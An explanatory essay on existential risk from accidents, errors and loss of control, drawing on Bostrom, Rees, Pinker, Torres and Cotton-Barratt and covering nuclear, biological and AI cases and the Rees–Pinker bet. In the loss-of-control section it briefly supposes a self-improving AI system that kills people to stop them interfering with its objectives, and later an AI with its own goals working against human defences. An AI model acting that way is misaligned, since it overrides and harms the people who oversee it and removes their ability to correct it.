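# Accident, error and loss of control as sources of existential risk

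## What counts as an accident, and when is a risk existential?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A few such risks come from nature, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Most of those that researchers now discuss come from human activity, particularly technologies that let a small number of people affect the whole world, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These technologies could cause a disaster on that scale through an accident as well as an attack. For example, a warning system can report missiles that do not exist, and a virus can escape from a laboratory unnoticed.

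Whether a disaster is existential depends on how much it destroys and whether humanity can recover. That is a separate question from whether it is an accident, which depends on what the people who set it off knew and wanted. Most accidents harm a few people, and most deliberate killing, including most war, leaves humanity's long-term prospects intact.

### When a risk is existential

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) classifies risks by how many people they endanger and whether the victims can recover. A risk is personal if it threatens one person, local if it threatens a region or group, and global if it threatens all of humankind. Harm is "endurable" if the victims can recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills or cripples them for good. For example, the theft of a car is personal and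 endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition excludes some terrible events. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable risk, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential either, though it might be terminal for the cities attacked. He added that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

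In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) listed three kinds of existential risk besides extinction. Humanity might survive but stagnate permanently, for instance by never rebuilding after a collapse. It might reach a very advanced state of technology that is bad and can't be repaired, or reach a good one and then ruin it. To show why recovery matters so much, Bostrom used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, since only the second would prevent all future human history. This judgement depends on Bostrom's moral assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and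 that it makes no difference when a life takes place. Someone who rejects these assumptions can still use his definition of existential risk, but will see less reason to treat the death of the last one per cent as the decisive loss.

A global catastrophe, by contrast, is very severe harm on a world scale from which recovery is still possible. There is no natural threshold for it, so any definition has to choose one. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) set a threshold for "civilizational devastation", which it defined as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of about eight billion is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.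 In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below existential catastrophe. He wanted to know how bad a prospect would have to be before people might reasonably accept much stronger surveillance or world government, and a disaster well short of extinction was bad enough. The figure is a minimum, so extinction also meets it. It marks the lower boundary of global catastrophe, while the upper boundary, where a catastrophe becomes existential, depends on the chance of recovery. In practice the upper boundary would be much harder to identify, because survivors could count the dead within a few years but could not know whether their descendants would rebuild.

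Under this definition, a risk depends on what people know at the time, so it can exist even if the harm later proves impossible. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom counted the first test, in 1945, as the first human-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet be sure.

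### Error or terror

Bostrom's grid does not classify risks by motive. The British astronomer Martin Rees, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, popularised the words "terror" and "error" for deliberate and accidental harm. Rees (2003), *Our final hour*, uses both words in its subtitle and in a chapter title. In a later essay for the website Edge, Rees warned that a few individuals could "via error or terror" cause a breakdown too sudden for governments to contain. Rees (2017), in *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, wrote of "bioerror and bioterror", and Rees (2020), in *Existential Risk*, applied the pair to biology, computer networks and AI.

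*Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) collects several examples of error and terror that are easy to tell apart. In the examples of error, a virus that researchers altered to understand pandemics leaks, tiny self-copying machines get loose and multiply, or programmers mistakenly give a superintelligent machine goals that lead it to destroy humankind. In the examples of terror, people who want mass destruction get hold of an engineered virus or a nuclear device. Rees's precedents for such people included Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that carried out attacks in the 1990s.

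The two words sort disasters by intention, regardless of size. A bet that Rees made in 2017 with the psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates this. Rees predicted, as UnHerd reported, that one "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. He would win the $400 whether a terrorist or a careless technician released the virus, but not if the outbreak was natural, however many it killed. The two men had still not settled the bet in June 2021, and Rees (2021) returned to it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. A million casualties would be terrible, but that is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold, so an error could win Rees the bet and still be far from existential.

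Rees's pair of error and terror works best for individuals and small groups. He also applied the idea of error to governments, writing in the *Edge* essay that the Cold War superpowers could several times have stumbled into nuclear war "through muddle or miscalculation". Still, Jones objects that a field built around error and terror tends to miss catastrophes for which no single person or small group is responsible. Her main example is climate change, which was neither intended nor caused by a single blunder.

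### Six origins

A 2020 classification by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, covers such cases. It sorts risks by how many people it takes to create them and by what those people know and want. They put the line between few and many at around a hundred thousand or a million people. They argue that the exact place hardly matters because most plausible risks lie well to one side of it, coming either from an individual, a company or a military unit, or from the population of a major power or the whole world.

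| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but unintended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | **Unseen risk:** a physics experiment starts a destructive process that its designers never imagined | **Accident risk:** an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory despite its safeguards | **Malicious risk:** terrorists release an engineered virus |
| **Many people** | **Latent risk:** countries burn coal and oil before anyone learns that this warms the climate | **Commons risk:** countries go on burning coal and oil after they have learned it | **Conflict risk:** great powers go to war |

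Natural risks, such as an asteroid strike, stand outside the table because nobody creates them.

Some of the cells are broader than their names suggest. A risk counts as unseen if the people doing the work are largely unaware of it, even if outsiders have noticed the danger. A malicious group only has to want to do harm, not cause extinction. Harm in war is also intentional, but usually as a means to something else, such as territory or security. Latent risks require very many people to stay ignorant for a long time, which is likely only where the damage is slow or indirect. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it made people ill, though the harm was far below the scale of extinction.

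The fossil-fuel examples also show that a risk can change class while the activity stays the same. Burning coal moved from latent to commons because people learned of the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by the state of mind of the people who create them because it bears on prevention. A careless laboratory and a terrorist cell, for example, call for different measures.

### Accident, error and loss of control

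In ordinary speech, an accident is a harmful event that the people who set it off did not intend, whether or not they foresaw it. The word therefore covers more than one cell of that table, since both unseen risks and accident risks become accidents when they come to pass. Latent and commons risks are also unintended, but a process such as a century of emissions is too gradual to count as an event.

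An error is a wrong action, judgement or calculation that can lead to an accident, though people catch many errors in time to prevent one. Bostrom's 2019 paper describes an error that did lead to an accident, in the American nuclear test known as Castle Bravo. In 1954 weapons scientists expected a new type of bomb to explode with a force of 6 megatons, and at most 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add to the reaction. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists meant to set off the bomb, so the accident was the harm to the islanders and the fishermen, not the explosion itself.

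Loss of control means that the people responsible for a process can no longer stop or steer it. This can happen with very different kinds of process. An epidemic, for example, grows without anyone deciding that it should, because each patient infects others. Health officials may be able to contain it while cases are few, but if the disease has a long incubation period, that time can pass before anyone sees the danger.

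Cotton-Barratt and colleagues single out military escalation as the main example of a spreading disaster that does depend on human decisions at every step. Each government may have full command of its own forces and want the fighting to end, while neither can control the sequence of attacks and retaliation.

Machines may be dangerous because of their speed. Trading programs can move share prices faster than any person can react, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite later work that traced most of the resulting miniature crashes to single large orders, not to a chain reaction among the programs. They also consider an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to keep them from interfering with its objectives. In 2020 they classed this as an unseen risk because nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. Although the system kills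 on purpose, the risk is still unintended in origin, because that class depends on the people who built the system, and they did not foresee this behaviour.

Loss of control can therefore occur whatever the motive. Terrorists who release a contagious virus intend harm, but they lose control of the virus within days. The fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test was an accident, but the explosion did not continue to sustain itself.

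### The same weapon, begun in two ways

Nuclear war shows most plainly that the same weapon can create risks of different classes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe one nuclear war that they class as an accident and another that they class as a conflict. In the first, an early-warning system malfunctions, and a nuclear power that believes it is minutes from destruction launches what turns out to be the first strike. Smoke and soot darken the sky, harvests fail, and humanity dies out in the nuclear winter. In the second, a conventional war goes badly and one side decides to use its nuclear weapons. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have averted kills them. The missiles may be identical in both wars, and in both a few decisions at the top of a chain of command release enormous destructive power.

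The first war is an accident even though the leaders who order the launch intend to fire and to kill, because they don't intend to start a nuclear war. They believe the enemy has already started one. To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether anyone would launch without the false belief. In the first case, nobody would launch without the false alarm, but in the second, leaders might launch even if they were perfectly informed.

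### Where the boundaries blur

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one class. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that awareness comes in degrees and that an intention to harm can be more or less central to what a person does. Climate change still falls between two of their classes, because people know that emissions do damage, but part of the danger is latent if the climate is far more sensitive than they expect. Wars also resemble commons risks, because the sides often fail to reach a settlement that would leave all of them better off.

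A deliberate policy can also create the conditions for an accident. Bostrom observed in 2002 that nuclear technology could in principle be used only for peaceful ends, but that in practice states built large arsenals and kept them ready to fire at short notice, which creates a risk of accidental war. A government may even make its control systems risky on purpose, to frighten an opponent with the possibility that it could lose control. It would then be creating the risk of war deliberately, even though it did not intend a war. Developers who knowingly take a risk because a rival might otherwise get ahead of them are in a similar position.

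Sometimes one class of event sets off another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife. Controllers had rerouted flights after a terrorist attack at another airport, and the resulting congestion forced aircraft to use the same route for taxiing and take-off. Terrorism and error both contributed to the collision, though neither the attackers nor the pilots intended it.

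The row for "many people" combines groups that helped to create the same commons risk, but hardly in the same sense. According to Jones, the richest tenth of the world's population accounted for 52 per cent of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half for 7 per cent.

In *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters*, the blogger jmkorhonen objects to treating natural risks as a separate class. He argues that nature supplies a hazard, but people turn it into a disaster through choices about where to live, how to build and whom to leave exposed. The poorest usually suffer most because they cannot afford safer ground or stronger houses. Decades of disaster research support this argument, which is most convincing for floods and earthquakes. It has less force for an asteroid large enough to stop harvests everywhere, since nowhere on Earth would be safe. Even then,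 human choices matter, because astronomers can search for such objects and governments can pay for ways to deflect them or for stores of food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep the natural class but accept much of the argument, noting that any account of a natural catastrophe has to explain why human prevention failed. The tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 had a natural cause, but the damage it did depended partly on the decision to put the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on that coast.

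## How does an unintended catastrophe differ from deliberate violence?

The distinction between an accident and an attack matters for prevention, even where the line is unclear. The threat of punishment may deter someone who means harm, but it has no effect on a worn valve. Accidents and attacks differ in who can cause them, what restrains those people, whether the cause adapts to defences, and how much everyone else wants to prevent the harm.

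### Anyone with access can cause an accident

An attack requires someone who has the means to do harm and also wants to do it, whereas an accident requires only the means. A virologist who doesn't want to hurt anyone could still release a dangerous virus by dropping a flask.

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2016) asked who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" that would wipe out humanity, if everyone had one. Anyone who wanted that outcome would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most governments and political terrorists want neither. North Korea's leaders want to stay in power and al-Qaeda wants to change how people live, so both need people to survive. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he expects to outlive him. Some religious sects have tried to bring on the end of the world, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to start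 a world war that its own members would survive. Others have killed themselves, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members died in 1997. Torres found no notable sect that had sought both its own death and the end of the world.

Torres still thought that some people might press the button, such as a school shooter who kills as many people as he can before killing himself, or a radical environmentalist who thinks the rest of nature would be better off without us. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) added negative utilitarians, who believe morality requires us to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer. More people might want to cripple civilisation permanently, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Ted Kaczynski, the American who carried out a series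 of bombings against industrial society, wanted to dismantle modern technology but did not seek human extinction.

Hostile people can have accidents too. A cult might accidentally release a pathogen while preparing an attack. A government might fire nuclear missiles to dominate its region and misjudge how many it could use without causing a nuclear winter. It would have intended the attack but not the resulting extinction. Anyone with access to the technology could therefore cause a catastrophe by mistake, whatever their motives.

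### Deterrence and good morals do not stop a slip

Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to act. In a joint article, Rees and Pinker wrote that governments, and even terrorists with specific aims, will always hesitate to release biological weapons because nobody can predict where the disease will spread. A technician who fails to notice a torn glove has not weighed any such consequences. Because people cannot decide not to make a mistake, punishment can reduce accidents only by leading them to take precautions. For example, fear of a lawsuit may persuade a company to replace its old equipment.

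Improving people's morals has the same limitation. Torres imagined two worlds to show why motives matter. In one, almost every citizen has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but all are peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon, within reach of a quarter of the population, but the inhabitants are psychopaths. Torres considered the second world more dangerous. Some philosophers have therefore discussed "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic changes to make people more empathetic and fair. But as Torres acknowledged, this might not protect the peaceful world from its own mistakes, since moral character has no apparent connection with avoiding errors.

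Torres takes different positions in the two articles on whether greater intelligence would help prevent errors. The later one cites studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents, and suggests enhancing people's thinking as well as their morals. In the earlier one, Torres argued that intelligence has no strong connection with avoiding errors, because the most intelligent species on Earth caused climate change and the loss of so many other species. But that comparison is mainly about power, since chimpanzees could not have changed the climate however careless they were. It therefore gives little reason to doubt that a more intelligent person makes fewer mistakes at a given task.

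### Attackers adapt, and most accidents do not

Attackers can adapt to safeguards, so security staff have to consider how they will react to each measure. If a laboratory installs a second airlock, for example, a thief may respond by bribing a guard. Accidental leaks involve no such adaptation, so engineers can study past ones and expect the next to have similar causes.

This difference is especially important for extinction, because the last survivors would be the hardest people to kill. Some would live on remote islands or in shelters stocked with food. An attacker who wanted everyone dead could search for them. An accident would cause extinction only if its effects, such as fallout or soot, happened to reach those people, or if the survivors could not support themselves afterwards.

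Some accidental causes do change. A virus evolves as variants that spread more easily replace others, but its evolution is not directed at killing everyone. Rees and Pinker note that a virus cannot keep spreading from a host it has killed, so a virus that becomes more lethal ordinarily becomes less transmissible. The 2011 experiments on H5N1 influenza alarmed many scientists because researchers had made the virus both more virulent and more transmissible. An AI system with its own goals could be a more serious exception, since people might create it by mistake and then find it working against their defences.

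Adaptive enemies also limit what people can safely publish. Laboratories learn from detailed reports of near misses at other laboratories, but a terrorist might use a detailed account of how a pathogen could kill millions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments would reveal dangerous information. Participants gave only numerical forecasts on these questions, in separate surveys. This caution hinders accident prevention, because outsiders can't check reasoning that nobody has written down.

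### Nearly everyone wants to prevent accidents, but some people hide them

Preventing an accident is usually in everyone's interest. Two hostile governments may each want the ability to destroy the other, but neither wants a false alarm to start a war, so they have a reason to share information about false alarms. Inside an organisation, a worker who notices a fault can report it openly and colleagues can help to fix it, whereas someone planning deliberate harm has to hide the plan from colleagues.

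Even people who want to prevent accidents may be unwilling to admit a mistake. A technician who reports a spill may lose their job, and a government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and prestige. The person who gives a warning bears the blame, while much of the benefit goes to others. Harsh penalties can therefore make people both more careful and less honest. If they hide small mistakes, the organisation loses its best chance to correct the fault before it causes a larger accident.

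Fear of blame can also make people reluctant to learn the truth afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to American intelligence officials, the origin of COVID-19 may never be settled because Chinese authorities have not cooperated. This lack of cooperation does not show that a laboratory caused the pandemic, since a government might be just as secretive about a natural outbreak that it had handled badly. Rees told Matt Ridley, a science writer who favours the laboratory theory, that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because he feared that identifying a villain would worsen relations between China and the United States. In their joint article, Rees and Pinker also worried that proof of a leak could turn people against science and lead to regulation that slowed disease research.

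### Torres's doomsday button

Torres used the doomsday button to argue that error could threaten humanity more than terror if dangerous technologies became widely available. Suppose 500 people in a world of ten billion each have a button, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. Humanity survives the decade only if none of them presses it, which has a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The chance of at least one accidental press is therefore 99.3 per cent, which Torres gave as 99.

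As more people hold a button, much smaller error rates become dangerous. Suppose that all ten billion people have one and that each has a 1 in 100 million chance of pressing it by accident. The expected number of presses is 100, and the chance that nobody presses is far less than one in a trillion trillion, even if nobody is hostile or especially careless.

Torres worried that hobbyists might one day handle dangerous microbes at home with almost no supervision. Professionals in highly regulated laboratories already make mistakes, and if hundreds of millions of amateurs did similar work, even a very low rate of error could produce many accidents. Torres is right that a tiny individual risk can become a large collective one. But showing that error is a greater threat than terrorism also requires an estimate of how often people would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

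### When error outweighs malice

Torres argued that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would do so deliberately. This is probably true, but a deliberate catastrophe could still be more likely, because a hostile person may well succeed in causing one, whereas a careful person would rarely do so by accident.

In a simple model, N people each have a button. Let *a* be the chance that a given holder presses it by accident in a given period, *f* the share of holders who are hostile, and *s* the chance that a hostile holder presses it successfully in the same period. The expected number of accidental presses is N × *a*, and the expected number of deliberate presses is N × *f* × *s*. N cancels out, so error is the greater threat only if *a* is larger than *f* × *s*.

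The table applies this test to Torres's two populations. The error rates come from the examples above, but the figures for hostile people are invented to show how the result can change.

| | 500 specialists | Ten billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error per holder (*a*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Hostile share (*f*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Success rate of hostile holders (*s*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
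| *f* × *s* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected accidental presses | 5 | 100 |
| Expected deliberate presses | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Among the specialists, error is ten times as great a threat as malice, since only five of them are hostile and nine out of ten attempts fail. In the larger population, malice is 50 times as great a threat as error, even though only one person in a million is hostile. With the same success rate, error would be the greater threat there only if fewer than 200 of the ten billion people were hostile, which is hard to believe given the kinds of people Torres thought might press the button.

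Wider access therefore worsens both threats, but whether error becomes the larger one depends on who gains access. The threat from error will probably grow faster if a laboratory hires poorly trained staff but screens them well for hostile intent, whereas the threat from malice may grow faster if a company sells a simple, reliable device to anyone who can pay.

A real biological weapon is much harder to use than a button, which supports Torres's case. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Someone who works with pathogens every day already has the expertise and material, and can release a pathogen by accident. Dario Amodei, the head of the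 AI company Anthropic, has warned that powerful AI could give hostile people the skill they lack, which would raise *s* in the model. Transformer points out that the evidence for such warnings is limited because nobody has yet carried out an attack of this kind.

When Pinker accepted his bet with Rees, he counted only two successful biological attacks. Followers of the guru Rajneesh in Oregon made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. He also mentioned an accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme, which killed 66 people, many more than both attacks together. This supports Torres to some extent, although three events are too few to establish a rate, and the Soviet anthrax was dangerous partly because a government had produced it as a weapon.

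### Two assumptions behind the near-certainty

The figure of 99.3 per cent assumes that the 500 people make their mistakes independently, but people who share equipment and training often make the same mistakes. Suppose the 500 work in 50 teams of ten, and in each team either everyone presses the button or nobody does. If each team has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it, the chance of at least one press falls to about 39.5 per cent. If all 500 depend on a single system that has a 1 per cent chance of failing and causing them all to press, the chance is only 1 per cent. The expected number of presses is five in every case, but presses after the first make no difference if the first has already killed everyone.

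Shared causes can make accidents more likely, since a crisis could put every team under pressure at once and raise all their error rates. But people may also learn from one team's near miss and improve procedures everywhere. Torres's calculation leaves out both possibilities because it keeps the error rate fixed.

It also assumes that nobody can respond once someone has pressed the button. Most real accidents take time to become catastrophes. A virus that infects a laboratory worker may infect nobody else, and if it does spread, doctors may isolate the patients before it reaches another city. Suppose that only one accidental press in 100 leads to disaster. With 500 independent holders and an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of disaster in a decade falls from 99.3 per cent to about 4.9 per cent, which would still be alarming.

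### An attacker can choose the worst option

The possibility of a response raises an important objection to Torres, because an attacker can look for the most dangerous pathogen available. An accident releases whatever a laboratory happens to be working on, most of which is poorly suited to killing everyone. Rees and Pinker describe the ultimate biological weapon as highly lethal, as contagious as the common cold, and slow to cause symptoms, so it could spread widely before anyone took countermeasures. A laboratory could accidentally release such a virus only if it already had one, but an attacker might set out to make it, release it in several cities at once, and try again if the first attempt failed.

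The comparison therefore also depends on how likely each kind of release is to become an existential catastrophe. In the example of the 500 specialists, five accidents and half an attack are expected per decade. If one accident in 10,000 leads to an existential catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes from error is 0.0005 per decade. If one attack in 100 does, the expected number from malice is 0.005. Malice would then contribute ten times as much existential risk as error, even though accidents are ten times as common as attacks. Similarly, error might cause most of the smaller disasters while malice accounts for most of the risk of extinction.

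Pinker answers that attackers are less capable than this picture suggests. A single evil genius rarely achieves a major technological feat, and complicated plots often fail because of incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. The two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also made bombs from propane tanks, but these failed to explode. Torres notes that the bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Rees replies that one success would be enough if the damage spread around the world.

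The objection is weaker for nuclear weapons. An accidental nuclear war would use weapons that governments had designed to be as destructive as possible and had already aimed at an enemy, so it could do about as much damage as a deliberate one. In biology, attackers can select and improve a weapon to make it more harmful than whatever a laboratory might release by accident, but a deliberate nuclear attack largely lacks that advantage over an accidental one.

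### What the decline of violence means for accidents

If people are becoming less violent, the hostile share of the population may also be falling. Pinker has argued that violence has declined over the long term, most fully in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). His evidence includes historical records suggesting that homicide rates in Western Europe fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. He also found that deaths in war had fallen unevenly as a share of the population since 1945. He thinks most people miss such trends because the news reports each day's worst events instead of a representative sample.

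Even if this evidence is right, it mainly concerns what people choose to do to each other. In the model it would lower *f*, the hostile share, but leave the error rate *a* unchanged. The same is true of several arguments Pinker made about the bet, such as that few people are eager for senseless destruction and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. That is a good reason to expect few attacks, but it does not make accidents less likely. Some of his reasons for expecting plots to fail even weaken his case here, because the mishaps and incompetence that ruin a terrorist's plan can also cause an accident in a legitimate laboratory.

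Pinker argues separately that safety from accidents has improved too. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he reported that the risk of dying in a car crash, a plane crash, a fire or an accident at work had fallen steeply in the United States. This seriously challenges anyone who treats human fallibility as a constant. Drivers still make mistakes, but seat belts and better roads make fewer of those mistakes fatal, without requiring people to become kinder or more intelligent.

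But much of this progress came from investigating one crash after another and seeing which changes saved lives. Nobody can learn in this way from an accident that ends civilisation, although smaller accidents and near misses may reveal some of the same faults. An average can also hide the danger of a single very large event. Rees compares progress with financial investment, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of steady gains. He argues that rare, extreme events make up most of the risk in biotechnology. Pinker agrees that wars and pandemics follow distributions with a "thick tail", in which the most extreme events are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely.

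The two men disagree more about how much weight to give the past. Pinker argues that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it. He also observes that predictions of doom have a poor record, and cites the Y2K bug, a common flaw in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos in 2000. The example is less clear than he suggests, because programmers spent years correcting the flaw, and some believe their work prevented serious harm. His first argument is sound for a bet that lasts a few years. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, someone who bets against it for four years will lose only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Over a century, though, the chance that it happens rises to about 9.5 per cent.

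### The Rees–Pinker wager

The bet on "bioterror or bioerror" tested this disagreement over a short period. Rees had posted his prediction on the website Long Bets, and Pinker took the other side in 2017. For Rees to win, a single event had to cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Rees argued that by then thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that governments would find regulations on them as hard to enforce as drug laws.

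The detailed terms, which Ostertag (2020) reproduced in *Better Long*, defined bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but arises "from inadvertence rather than evil intent". The casualty count would be the highest figure from a short list of health bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ideally, it would exclude deaths that the pathogen caused indirectly and include survivors who needed hospital treatment, so a million casualties could mean far fewer than a million deaths.

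COVID-19 easily passed the threshold. By Ridley's account, it had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020, and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed that this was not yet certain enough and postponed the decision.

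In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. According to Ridley, none had done so by December 2024. The list included the WHO, the Chinese health agency and the defunct Public Health England. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither man had foreseen how hard it would be to identify the cause of such an event, so they had decided to rely on a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, with its own criterion and deadline.

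The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which had the same threshold and deadline, resolved to "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule. Later statements have not changed this result. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, but it is not a health agency and the deadline had passed. Members of a WHO advisory group concluded in *COVID's origins* that most peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, though they could not be certain without more information.

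The result is weak evidence about how likely biological accidents are. The rule depended on what health agencies were willing to say, and most of them had reasons to say nothing whether or not a leak had occurred. Shortly before the deadline, Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to win the bet even though he put the probability of a leak at 0.6.

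## Why does a mistake do more harm as technology grows more powerful?

In his bet with Pinker, Rees assumed that a single careless act could cause a million casualties. For most of history, no such act could have done so. A cook who left a fire unattended might burn down a town, but the fire would not have spread much further. Only natural disasters could threaten the whole species, and they rarely did. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites other researchers' estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. The estimate is based on the record of past disasters and how long mammal species usually last.

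Bostrom argued in 2013 that humanity's record of survival offers little reassurance about technology, because people have no experience of surviving the dangers they are now creating. "As our powers expand, so will the scale of their potential consequences", he wrote, and he meant unintended consequences too. But misuse of a more powerful tool does more damage only if nothing contains the damage, and technology also provides many of the means to contain it.

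### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence between an ordinary mishap and human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. For a given risk over a given period, they write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

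Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineered virus has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping and causing a serious outbreak this century, that 1 such outbreak in 20 would become a global catastrophe, and that 1 global catastrophe in 100 would kill everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. Halving any of the three factors halves the result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending money on whichever is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, the chance of the catastrophe becoming global would not be the easiest to halve, since the damage would spread around the world before anyone could respond. Telescopes that find asteroids early would lower the chance of a strike, and food reserves would lower the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

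A technology that weakens several defences at once is dangerous because the three factors multiply. If it doubles each one, extinction becomes eight times as likely, although no single change looks dramatic.

The formula covers only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk. It includes a collapse that leaves people too weak to survive a later disaster, but not one in which they live on indefinitely with no hope of recovery.

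### How technology enlarges a mistake

Technology can put more force behind each act. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected. The excess was equivalent to nine million tonnes of TNT, whereas the same proportional error with one tonne of TNT in a quarry would have added a tonne and a half. More force mainly raises *g*, because an accident may already be very large when people can first respond. It can also raise *e* if the effects spread far from the accident, for example when soot in the upper atmosphere ruins harvests everywhere.

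As a technology grows more powerful, its failures have to become proportionally rarer to keep the average harm from rising. Suppose a machine fails once every ten years and kills 100 people each time, an average of ten deaths a year. If a more powerful model kills 1,000 people each time it fails, the average stays the same only if it fails once a century. That may be hard to achieve, and harder still to confirm, because one failure in a century gives engineers much less to learn from than ten.

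People can also do great harm with little force of their own if they control a large system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage, meaning that the damage grows enormously in one or a few steps. For example, a handful of people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war. Nature has a few such weak points, such as a species whose loss would bring down an ecosystem, but they are more common in systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. Leverage raises *g* because it leaves so few opportunities to intervene, but it also makes a safeguard at the right point unusually valuable. If a second officer has to confirm every order and would catch nine out of ten mistaken ones, that rule removes nine-tenths of the danger from mistaken orders.

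Some kinds of harm multiply on their own. A chemical spill gets weaker as it spreads, but an epidemic can grow because each new patient can infect others. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about 1,000 in a month and more than a million in two months. A response that starts nine days late faces eight times as many cases. Slowing the spread also helps a great deal. If cases doubled every six days instead, there would be only about 1,000 after two months.

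In 2002, Bostrom discussed a similar danger from bacteria-sized machines that could copy themselves and feed on organic matter. He was less concerned about an accident than about deliberate misuse, because careful engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any copying error disabled them. A virus may lack such limits. A long incubation period may also raise *e*, although the disease would still have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples to cause extinction directly.

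Connections between systems let a failure in one place cause another elsewhere. Bostrom pointed out that travel, the food trade and city life all help a new disease spread quickly to a large share of the world's population. Connections can also disable defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plans for a power cut on computers that need mains power. In the Tenerife collision, congestion disabled prevention, or *c*. Two global catastrophes in quick succession might also cause extinction even if neither would alone, which concerns *e*.

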